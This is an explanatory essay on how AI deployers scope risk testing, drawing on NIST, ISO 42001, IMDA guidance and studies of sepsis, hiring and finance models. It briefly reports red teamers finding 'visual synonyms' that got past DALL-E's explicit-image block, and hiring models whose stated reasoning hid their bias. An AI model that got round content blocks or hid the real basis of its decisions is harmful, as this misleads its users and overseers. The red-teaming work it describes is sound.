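# How Deploying Organizations Choose Which AI Risks to Test and Which to Skip

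## Who tests an AI system in use, and how a list of tests is drawn up

An organization about to deploy an AI system can usually pay for only a few tests, but the system can fail in many more ways than those tests will cover. A hospital with a new chatbot might worry about wrong medical advice, leaked records, worse advice for some patients than for others, abusive replies, or users who trick the system into ignoring its instructions. Choosing which of these risks to test is called scoping, and it happens before any testing starts. The organization then launches the system knowing rather little about the risks it didn't test.

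The organization that makes the choice is the deployer: it uses the system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the model inside. The developer is the company or group that trained that model. Some organizations are both, but buying is more common than building. Among US hospitals that use predictive AI, 74% get models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, 68% from other outside suppliers, and 55% build some themselves, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. (The figures overlap because many hospitals do more than one of these.)

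Mitigation is a broader term than testing and covers any step that reduces a risk. A test can be such a step, but so can a filter on the chatbot's replies, a rule that a nurse reads them first, or an instruction telling the model not to discriminate. An organization can therefore truthfully report that it has mitigated a risk it has never tested for.

### Why the developer's tests do not settle the matter

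Most large developers test their models before release, and a deployer can reasonably use the results, but they describe only the model, which is one part of a deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which deals with the text-generating models behind chatbots, lists six parts: the model, the prompts and context around it, the data it can reach, the tools it can operate, the authority its owner has delegated to it, and the arrangements for human oversight. The same model can fail in new ways if any of the other five parts changes.

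Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, also supplies a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the model's second version through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The model ranked patients by risk about as well as Epic had reported. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the company had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got 0.82 to 0.92. But the score at which to sound the alarm differed between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had copied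 Emory's setting. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged, depending on the site, had sepsis.

In hiring, a mitigation that works in a simple test may fail under realistic conditions. Earlier studies had found that telling the model to ignore race and gender removed measurable bias, but their tests included little beyond a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the test with leading models of that year, then added details a real employer would include: a company name, text from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The models then favored Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports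 a similar tilt toward women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés, despite an explicit instruction to disregard name and gender. An employer that relied on such an instruction without testing it under realistic conditions would have missed this bias.

In finance, the meaning of "unsafe" also changes with the business. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, by Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025), reports a test of four ready-made guardrails (filters that screen what users type and what the system answers) on 10,400 inputs from a testing exercise for financial systems. In their default settings, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the 5,898 unsafe inputs. Almost all of them missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund. Most chatbots can answer that question harmlessly, but a brokerage must follow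 rules on recommending investments. The guardrails generally caught talk of crime, violence and racial discrimination, which their makers had built them to catch. When the team rewrote the guardrails' instructions to cover the financial categories, the best one caught 35% of the unsafe inputs but also flagged a third of ordinary business questions.

US bank regulators take a similar view. *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies, warns that practices that work at one bank may be ineffective at another that uses a model for a different purpose. The guidance covers the validation of vendors' products, but it is not binding and excludes generative AI.

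### What each method can and cannot find

The cheapest method is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way each time so that different systems can be compared. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a benchmark called AILuminate for content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries. It lists none for biased decisions or data leakage, because those depend on what the system decides and which records it can reach. Benchmarks can also miss the effects of changes that the deployer makes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers adjusted models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing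 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the faults. It is useful for finding failures that no benchmark covers. Outside testers whom OpenAI recruited for its image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got past the block on sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened the block before launch (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). But red teaming's results depend heavily on who is on the team and what instructions they have. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red teaming looks for flaws in the model and overlooks the users and the organization around it.

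An audit examines a system, or an organization's conduct, against stated criteria, and usually someone other than the operator carries it out. The sepsis study included a small audit in which Wong and colleagues compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Such an audit can show whether performance differs among those groups, but it won't reveal a difference between patients who speak English and those who don't unless someone includes language in the criteria.

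An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may affect and how. The EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Impact assessments are especially useful because they can include people who never use the system, such as the patients of a doctor who consults a diagnostic tool. But they describe expected effects and do not, on their own, measure how the system behaves.

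Monitoring, finally, covers any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. The sepsis thresholds came from this kind of data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that tests before launch take place in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Monitoring can pick up failures that arise from that variety, but only after real people have encountered them. The paper's six proposed categories include "large-scale impacts", but to keep the subject manageable it covers only measurements of the system and whatever interacts with it directly, leaving out social indicators and wider economic trends.

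A clean result from any of these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio and colleagues write that when red teamers find no risk, the risk is not necessarily low, since bugs often escape detection, especially when the team has little access or money. Even a well-run test has statistical limits. If a chatbot answers 300 questions, drawn at random from real use, without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 10,000 conversations a day, that would mean 100 failures daily. The 1% figure also covers only the kind of failure the testers were looking for.

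### From a description of the use to a test plan

Guides use different terms, but the order of steps is fairly standard. IMDA, which drew on trials with more than 30 companies, illustrates much of it with a medical chatbot.

The team first describes how the chatbot will be used, which is to summarize medical histories and give triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care). It then lists the risks, either by starting from a long published catalog and removing what does not fit, or by starting from what matters to the deployer and to the people affected. IMDA says the second way is often faster but may require the team to justify its decisions afterward. Ahmad and colleagues suggest framing each entry as a question, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", so that it at least identifies who could be harmed.

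Next the team scores each risk for likelihood and severity, either as high, medium or low or with numbers. Severity is higher if the victims may be children or sick people, or if a failure could spread to connected systems. Likelihood is higher if the system acts without human review or produces more than reviewers can keep up with. The team then compares the scores with the organization's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept to achieve its aims. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework leaves the organization to set this level. The team expresses the tolerance in the test plan as a pass mark. IMDA wants a pass mark of zero failures for known prompts that elicit illegal content, and advises teams to fix all pass marks before testing so that nobody changes them after seeing the results.

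The team then shortens the list again to fit its budget. A team that cannot afford a full benchmark may run part of it, or run all of it once and repeat only the questions with borderline answers. The remaining risks go into the plan, and each needs a test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) pairs risk categories with test types such as sets of questions with approved answers, probes for privacy and bias, and suites that the team reruns after every update.

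### Where a risk drops out

A risk can leave this process at two points, and they leave different traces.

A risk may never enter the list. *LITMUS* (2026), which proposes "risk cards" that tie each risk of a given use to documented evidence, says that systematic inventories of this kind do not exist, so teams work from memory, general catalogs or a language model's suggestions. In the financial study, for example, Gehrmann and colleagues organized their categories around three parties: firms that invest, firms that sell and trade securities, and technology vendors. Elsewhere in the paper they mention that if many firms rely on generative AI for their analysis, its biases could shape investment strategies across the whole market, but none of the eleven categories they tested covers this risk. Such an effect would be odd to look for in a single question and answer, and no one firm would have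 caused it.

A risk can also make the list but score too low to be tested. For the medical chatbot, IMDA suggests that data leakage could be less of a concern because only staff will use it. That is sensible up to a point, but hospital staff can also read records they shouldn't, and IMDA does advise a few simple tests even for low-scoring risks. A risk can get little coverage even when nobody scores it. Discrimination was one of the Bloomberg team's categories, but it accounts for only 10 of their 5,898 unsafe inputs. The collection had not targeted it, and the testers were reluctant to type discriminatory inputs.

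A low score leaves a record with which a reviewer can argue. A risk that nobody listed leaves nothing.

Organizational exposure influences the choice of tests at both points. It means the money, business or reputation an organization could lose, and the lawsuits or fines it could face, if the system failed. IMDA reports that organizations generally call a risk "material" when bad output would have reputational or legal implications. It lists physical safety, people's life chances and the social fabric afterward, as "other common considerations". This is a regulator's description of common practice, not a measurement, but it suggests that harms with little legal or reputational effect on the organization are likely to score low.

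Two kinds of harm are candidates, and people often confuse them. Diffuse harm spreads over many people or over society, and is small for each person or hard to trace to one system. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes AI assistants that narrow their users' choices so gradually over weeks or months that checking any single interaction reveals nothing wrong. Low-liability harm is harm that the organization causing it is unlikely to have to pay for. Its victim may be easy to identify and badly hurt. For example, a product might wrongly reject a person's application after a supplier has changed the underlying model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how people in that position can be sent from one company's support desk to another's, with each company able to blame the next, and never obtain redress.

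Harm spread across many people can still be expensive for the organization that causes it. A leak of a million customers' email addresses may do little harm to each customer but lead to a fine and a class action against the company, so the company will probably test for it.

### When an omission is a gap

Whether a risk counts as skipped depends on the list of risks the tests were expected to cover. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to its framework, names twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. A payroll assistant that can only look up leave balances does not need a test for that, but the risk would count as skipped if the assistant's tests were compared with all twelve.

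*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 70.7% of US hospitals with machine learning in their record systems checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 56.9% checked them for bias. Some of that difference is surely neglect, but some may come from models that forecast bed occupancy, where unfairness between patients hardly arises. The percentages alone don't show how much each contributes.

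A fairer baseline for identifying missing tests is the set of risks that could plausibly harm somebody in this particular use, whether or not the deployer would be affected. The deployer's own risk list can't serve as the baseline because any risk left off it would not count as missing. Skipping a risk in the broader set can still be justified, for instance when the developer has already tested for it under conditions close enough to the deployer's own. The omission is a gap if there is no such reason, or if the only reason is that the harm would fall on others.

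Even with a short list, it can be hard to judge whether a risk was left out for good reason. CREX, a start-up in IMDA's guide, uses hotels' invoices and electricity bills to estimate their carbon emissions. It chose to test for wrong figures, manipulation by people who want a "zero-emission" result, and leaks of customers' data. It did not name biased decisions as a key risk. Bias could matter even for software that reads electricity bills, because IMDA's definition includes unfairness to organizations and CREX expects booking systems to rank hotels on its reports. If the estimates run high for small hotels with untidy paperwork, those hotels would lose guests, probably without ever learning why.

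## The case for letting each organization set its own priorities

CREX chose its own tests, and most official US guidance would leave that choice with it. The case for this starts from the claim that risk depends more on what people do with a system than on how advanced it is. For example, the OCC (2026) writes in a framework for bank examiners that a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. (The OCC now writes "super intelligence" instead of AI because a presidential order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to switch terms, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*.) The OCC also suggests that banks tighten their controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow.

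If an AI system's risks depend on how it is used, whoever knows that use should choose the tests, and that is rarely the developer. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the main statement of this view, says that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used". A hospital knows who will type into its chatbot, which records the chatbot can open and whether a nurse reads the replies. The sepsis thresholds also support this view, because they differed from site to site.

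Setting its own priorities also lets an organization spend its testing budget on the risks that apply to it. Suppose a deployer can pay experts to check 1,200 answers. If it spreads them evenly over twelve risks, each gets 100, and finding no failures rules out failure rates above about 3% (at 95% confidence). If only four of the risks apply to its use, it could check 300 answers for each, and finding no failures would rule out rates above about 1%. A uniform list would make it spend two thirds of its budget on failures that can't happen. NIST similarly warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice" and that unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. It also values flexibility because new risks keep emerging, and a fixed list would omit them until somebody updated it.

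This arithmetic matters less when a test is cheap, as a ready-made benchmark with automatic scoring often is. It also depends on the list allowing no exemptions. A rule could require every deployer to consider the same twelve risks but let a deployer explain why eight of them do not apply, which would take a few paragraphs instead of 800 checked answers. Scarce money is therefore a much stronger argument against making everyone run the same tests than against making everyone account for the same risks.

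### How the NIST framework works

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* took 18 months to develop, with contributions from more than 240 organizations in industry, academia, civil society and government, according to its overview page. NIST sorts the possible harms by who or what suffers them, and harm to organizations is only part of what it means by AI risk. Harm to people includes the loss of one person's rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and damage to society, for instance to democratic participation. Harm to an organization includes lost money, disrupted business and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem covers connected systems such as supply chains and global finance, as well as the natural environment.

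NIST divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and breaks these down into 72 numbered outcomes that an organization can aim for. Suppose a letting agency, whose clients are landlords, wants a language model to summarize rental applications and score the applicants. Govern covers the agency's policies, including who is responsible for the system and how the agency decides how much risk management it needs. Under Map, the agency describes how the model will be used and its possible effects on "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet". It might note that the model could give lower scores to people with foreign names, and that if rival agencies use the same model, an applicant with a low score could be unable to rent anywhere in the city. Under Measure, the agency chooses ways to assess these risks, and under Manage, it decides what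 to do about them, including whether to launch the system.

The agency could follow all of this and never test whether its model shuts anyone out of a city. NIST lets organizations select outcomes according to their resources and capabilities, so the agency can leave some out. Even if it keeps them all, under the first Measure outcome it should start with the most significant risks and properly document those that "will not – or cannot – be measured". That requirement is the same whether the team is unable to measure a risk or has decided not to. If the agency does measure the risk and finds it large, it can accept it, which is one of the four responses NIST lists, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding.

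NIST wants teams to communicate about impacts "more broadly", but it does not tell them to publish such a note or show it to the applicants.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Section 1.2.2 of NIST's framework says that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk is "highly contextual" and organizations differ in their priorities and resources. It says organizations should follow any limits already set by law or their industry. Where there are none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own, though NIST does not explain what would make one unreasonable.

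In Section 1.2.3 of its framework, NIST gives the most urgent attention to "risks which the organization determines to be highest" in a given use, and a low-risk use may get less. NIST also limits this discretion. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it says that development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk. Among safety risks, it puts those of serious injury or death first.

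These limits work well for a chatbot that tells patients to double their dose, because somebody will probably notice. They work less well for the letting agency, whose model might be significantly harming some applicants. Nobody would know without a test, and the framework leaves testing up to the agency.

### The Generative AI Profile

The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile, published as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), are:

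- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that the system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- poor arrangements between people and the system, such as over-reliance or emotional attachment
- damage to information integrity, including misinformation
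- weaker information security
- violations of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- faults in components from suppliers, or components that nobody can trace.

Organizations don't have to test for all twelve risks. They "may choose to tailor how they measure" the risks to the model and its use, and may put their resources where harm is most likely and most severe. Whether a suggested action applies depends on "organizational considerations and their unique uses of GAI systems". (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI.) For the letting agency, this is mostly common sense. It can ignore weapons risks, but it should worry about leaking bank statements, giving some ethnic groups lower scores, and producing a summary that invents an eviction.

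The Profile is more explicit than the 2023 framework about harms that no single organization causes. NIST describes risks at the "ecosystem level", beyond one system or organization, such as effects on labor markets, access to opportunity and the creative economies. Another example, which matches the letting agency's citywide problem almost exactly, is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organizations rely on the same model for important decisions and so fail in the same way at the same time.

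NIST suggests only modest actions on such risks. One that mentions monoculture by name is to keep an up-to-date ranking of risks, "potentially including" special levels for it. That would put the problem on the agency's list but wouldn't test for it. Another is to reevaluate the organization's risk tolerance in light of several broad dangers, among them "impacts on democratic processes". Labor markets have no entry of their own among NIST's twelve risks. NIST also limited the list to risks that had empirical evidence in 2024. That rule sensibly avoids speculation, but it favors harms that show up quickly in a single system over those that build up slowly across many.

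The accompanying Playbook, a collection of suggested actions for the 2023 framework, is looser still. NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to their "industry use case or interests". The argument from context doesn't justify including "or interests". If a risk can't arise in a particular use, anyone could accept that as a good reason to skip the test. But people exposed to a risk that does arise have no reason to accept the organization's lack of interest as grounds for skipping it.

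ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from two international standards bodies, also leaves the choice to the organization but requires a fuller account of it. An outside auditor can certify that an organization meets the standard, so its clauses are binding on anyone who wants the certificate. Under clause 6.1, the organization sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and chooses how to treat them. It must then compare its choices with a list of 38 controls and justify each control it includes or leaves out. It may leave out a control because its own risk assessment found no need for it. The standard is firmer than NIST on harm to others. Clause 6.1.4 requires the organization to assess the possible consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results when it assesses its risks. A certified letting agency would therefore have to write something about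 the applicants its model turns away and about wider effects on society, but it could do so without testing for a citywide lockout.

### The revision since 2025

The NIST framework may soon mention fewer harms to society. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary*.

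NIST appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page said that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August the notice above the summary still described the revision as in progress. The Playbook will follow once the framework is done. NIST's AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), changed on September 30, the day after the order on terminology, but still listed the framework under its old name. NIST has also started work on an addition, a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it on April 7, 2026.

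A literal edit of the 2023 text might be fairly small. It would certainly affect the part of Govern about who is involved in risk decisions, which prioritizes workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. But the outcome on environmental impact does not mention climate change by name. Misinformation appears mainly in the Generative AI Profile, and the instruction, as NIST reports it, names only the 2023 framework.

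Because the framework never required anyone to test for these harms, deleting them would remove no duty. But a team that takes its list of risks from the framework might then never think of them. The episode also offers some support for leaving priorities to organizations, because a government's list changes when the government does, and a deployer that worked out its own risks in 2024 need not drop one just because NIST does.

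### Knowing about a harm and having a reason to test for it

The letting agency may know that its model could turn away good tenants and still see little point in testing for it, because its clients are landlords and there are usually other applicants. Knowing the context does not give an organization a motive to test, and NIST largely concedes this. It writes that using the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". Those incentives depend on commitment from senior managers and may require a change of culture in the organization or its industry.

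NIST, adapting an international vocabulary of risk management, defines risk tolerance as the "readiness to bear the risk" in pursuit of one's objectives. That definition suits a company risking its own money, but it makes it easy to miss that the family, not the agency, bears the risk of failing to find a home. The agency's tolerance is therefore a decision about how much risk other people will bear. NIST itself notes a page later that the risk left over after treatment "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

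Defenders reasonably reply that the framework was only meant to supply a method, and that the motive to test comes from elsewhere. US fair-housing law prohibits discrimination against renters, so the agency already has a reason to test for ethnic bias. Texas gives organizations that substantially follow NIST's guidance a legal defense, which is at least a reason to adopt it. Examiners can question a bank's choices, which may be why the OCC is comfortable leaving so much to each bank's judgment. Giving the choice to somebody else would not necessarily help. An outside tester may care no more about the applicants than the agency does, and will know less about how the agency works.

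That reply holds where law or reputation gives an organization a motive to act, but where a harm carries little liability, there may be nobody to supply that motive. NIST's advice to manage AI alongside an organization's other major risks could make this problem harder to see. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk, recommends describing risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them and divide up the budget. A hospital would still count harm to patients, because treating patients is its mission. But an applicant who loses a flat and never finds out why has no effect on the letting agency's revenue, mission or reputation, so the agency would rate that risk near zero, however well it understood it.

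### People the deployer never meets

Even a well-meaning deployer that knows its use of a system better than anyone can judge the risk poorly, because it may know its own side of the situation much better than the other. The agency talks to landlords every day and to most applicants once, if at all. NIST recognizes that the people a system harms "are not always direct users", and that deployers may not realize how far the risks of their particular use differ from those the developer had in mind. The developer also may not disclose how it measured risk.

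NIST's answer is to ask the people affected. Several of its outcomes call for feedback from outside the team on effects on individuals and society, ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal decisions, and consultation with those communities when the organization assesses its system. For the letting agency, this could be as simple as telling rejected applicants that a model scored them and giving them an address to write to, so that the agency would probably learn about invented evictions quickly.

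But the agency also decides whether to consult affected communities, since the outcome on assessments calls for consulting them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An agency that considers the risk to applicants minor will see little need to consult them, even though they are the people most likely to tell it that the risk isn't minor. NIST could address this by making some consultation a fixed part of the process whatever the agency's risk tolerance, though this would still be advice because the framework is voluntary.

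Defenders can also reply that nobody knows the agency's applicants better than the agency does. A regulator in the capital has never met them, and neither has the company that trained the model. This seems right for errors in individual cases, and the agency is the natural place to look for those. But it is wrong about monoculture, because the agency sees only its own rejections and cannot tell whether the same people are being rejected everywhere else. A supplier whose model scores applicants for forty agencies could check that quickly if it kept the scores and had permission to compare them.

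## The case that such priorities leave out harm to others

Neither the supplier nor any of the forty agencies would earn anything by running that check. The argument against leaving the choice of tests to deployers generalizes from cases like this one. It has three premises:

1. Organizations rank risks by what a failure would be likely to cost them.
2. For some harms, little of the cost comes back to the organization that causes it.
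3. Testing budgets run out before the list of risks does.

If all three premises hold, organizations will tend not to test for the harms described in the second, even when those harms are larger than the ones they do test for. This can happen even if an organization is neither callous nor badly informed. Economists call such harms externalities because they fall on someone other than the party whose decision causes them.

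### A lender with six risks and money for three tests

In this invented example, a lender gives its customers an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts, suggests products and helps decide on loans. The lender has listed six risks and can afford three tests. The invented figures are yearly averages in millions of dollars.

| Risk | Harm to everyone | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|
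| Data leak | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Wrong account information | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| An abusive reply that becomes news | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Worse answers for people who write in a dialect | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Slightly worse product advice for many users | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| Lending decisions that grow alike across lenders | 4.0 | 0 |

The lender's loss from the abusive reply is larger than the net loss to everyone, including the lender, because most of the lender's loss is business that goes to its rivals, and their gain offsets it.

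The lender ranks the risks by the right-hand column and tests for the first three. These tests cover $3.3 million of the $3.54 million it stands to lose, or 93%, but only $3.7 million of the $12.5 million of harm to everyone, or 30%. Ranking by total harm would pick the lending decisions, the dialect speakers and the data leak, and would cover 72% of that harm. It would also leave the lender exposed to another $1.55 million a year in losses, so the lender has a sound business reason to prefer its own list.

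The example assumes that all six tests cost the same and work equally well, and that the lender fixes whatever they find, so each test removes all the harm it targets. This is least plausible for the last row, because one lender sees only its own decisions. If that test removed less than 45% of the harm, it would be worth less than $1.8 million, and the test for product advice would replace it in the ranking by total harm. But the lender would still skip the tests for product advice and dialect speakers.

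Adding up harms in dollars is more questionable. Suppose the $3.0 million is the total lost by 30,000 dialect speakers at $100 each, and the $1.5 million is the total lost by 150 customers at $10,000 each because the assistant misstated what they owed. Many people would want to protect the 150 first, so total harm is only a rough standard. The lender does protect the 150, but only because they could and would demand their money back.

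The third premise matters less than it first appears. Suppose each test costs $100,000 a year and the lender can buy as many as it likes. It would add the test for dialect speakers, which saves it $150,000, and then stop, because the test for product advice would save it only $90,000 and the last one nothing. A bigger budget therefore helps with harms that cost the organization a moderate amount, but no budget is big enough to make a test with no return worth buying. (A credible threat of lawsuits could also get the dialect speakers tested, by raising the lender's cost above the $0.8 million of an abusive reply.)

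The lender might still do something about the risks it doesn't test. Instructing the assistant to serve all dialects equally well costs almost nothing, so even $0.15 million a year would justify it. The lender could then list the risk as mitigated without knowing whether the instruction works.

### Whether organizations rank risks by their own cost

The first premise comes from writing about auditors. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) distinguished primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation because of the error. Power argued that professions, insurers and governments, which are supposed to handle risks for other people, were giving a growing share of their attention to secondary risk.

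Power inferred the trend partly from looking through 20 years of accountancy magazines. Power called these observations "impressionistic", so the trend is a plausible hypothesis, not a measurement. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) later made the broader claim that concern for reputation pervades how organizations direct their attention.

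In *A theory of risk colonization*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) similarly distinguished societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator itself or the legitimacy of its rules and methods. When governments make regulators more open and accountable, they expose the limits of what regulators can do, which creates institutional risks. Trying to manage those risks then changes how regulators see societal risks.

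In a short version of the theory, published in the magazine of CARR (2006), a research center at the London School of Economics, Rothstein accepts that regulators who worry about risks to themselves may make sounder decisions. But Rothstein also warns that they may protect themselves at society's expense, for example by attending to whatever could end up on a front page. They can also misjudge what threatens them, as when some British local authorities took down hanging baskets although nobody had had an accident.

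Rothstein and co-authors wrote about bodies with a public duty to manage societal risks. A lender has no such general duty, so the premise is, if anything, more plausible for companies. The theory also suggests that a regulator that took over choosing the tests would have its own bias.

For AI, the evidence is mostly about how people think risk management should work. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, places NIST's framework in the tradition of enterprise risk management, in which companies organize to reduce their own risks, often to avoid legal liability or market losses. NIST asks for more than that, but Kaminski is skeptical that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when nobody outside can check.

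Security testing can also leave out harm to people outside the organization. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging AI red teams with the older red teams that attack computer networks. It notes that the older kind is mainly concerned with harm to organizations, such as lost money or reputation. The paper urges these teams to consider AI's wider risks, but its first recommendation is to work out the "business or mission value" of what an attacker could reach. It recommends bringing in psychologists or sociologists if the exercise's goals include social and psychological harm. An organization that hires a red team usually has a large say in those goals, so its own priorities can determine whether anyone looks for such harm.

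Companies' annual reports are also evidence for the premise, but weaker evidence than they seem. US public companies must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. The companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. But a 10-K covers risks to the company or its securities, so a lender that tested carefully for harm to others would have no particular reason to say so there.

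Professional ethics is one objection to the first premise, since a doctor who helps test a hospital's chatbot will probably worry about patients whether or not they could sue. Power thought that defensive procedures crowd out this judgment, because people who must document everything start to worry about being seen to break rules and lose sight of the primary risk. University references, for instance, had become so cautious that employers hired consultants to look into candidates instead. Power describes a pressure on professional ethics but doesn't show that professionals give in to it. A more basic limit is that professionals usually owe their duties to a client or patient. The lender's staff may feel strongly about their own customers, but they have no comparable duty to someone every other lender has turned down.

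Staff can also press for tests that the company's own interests wouldn't justify. An engineer who grew up speaking the dialect may notice the assistant's poor answers and insist on measuring them. Kaminski observes that enterprise risk management relies heavily on a company's culture, including whether employees feel able to challenge their managers. Staff pressure is probably one of the main reasons companies run cheap tests for losses that fall on other people. But it depends on who works there, and nobody at the lender will personally experience the effects of lending decisions becoming more alike.

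Even a lender that sincerely tries to count everyone's losses can miss some. Kaminski argues that scoring risks by likelihood and measurable harm can hide harms that are hard to measure. The lender can estimate the cost of a data leak from past leaks, but it has no such record for the harm of lending decisions becoming more alike, and it can easily treat the missing estimate as zero.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Kaminski points out that risk analysis has often used the average adult white man as its benchmark, which leaves out everyone else's needs. If 5% of the lender's customers write in a dialect and get wrong answers 20% of the time, while everyone else gets them 4% of the time, the overall error rate is 4.8%. A team that looked only at the overall rate would hardly notice the problem.

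The first premise is too strong if it means that organizations consider only their own cost. The argument requires only that this cost has a large influence on the ranking and that other influences don't reliably make up for it.

### Whether the cost comes back

Kaminski writes that risks are often externalities and that, without some form of regulation, a firm may have no incentive to pay for reducing them. Reputation might provide that incentive, because a company that harms strangers may lose customers who read about it.

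This certainly happens, but the penalty depends more on publicity than on the size of the harm. In 1995 Shell tried to dispose of Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea. According to Power, calculations showed that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm, but campaigners organized a boycott of Shell's filling stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money. If the calculations were right, the threat to Shell's reputation favored a more harmful option.

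Accountants call an error material if it is large enough to matter. Power says that reputation turns this idea "upside down", because even a minor fine can have large repercussions. The abusive reply in the example can too, because a screenshot of a lender's chatbot insulting a widow makes an easy news story. No screenshot can show that 30,000 people got slightly worse answers, but a journalist could still run the comparison and publish it, and the lender's cost would then rise sharply. Reputation therefore gives companies a reason to test for harms that outsiders can discover fairly easily, and much less reason to test for the rest.

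Defenders can also argue that far-sighted managers at a lender would take serious harm to society into account, because the lender needs a prosperous public to lend to and such harm should eventually reduce its profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why foresight may not be enough. In its mathematical model, several identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves a firm *s*, but the displaced worker then spends less, which costs the industry *ℓ* in lost sales. If *N* firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss.

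Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and a constant *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Each firm earns most by automating a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, but all the firms together would earn most at the lower share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, as long as both shares lie between zero and one.

Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so *s* is $70. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of what displaced workers lose, *ℓ* is $35. With ten firms, each bears only $3.50 of that $35 and automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for all ten. Only a monopolist, which bears the whole $35, automates the best amount. The ten firms can all foresee this, but each does best by automating this much whatever the others do.

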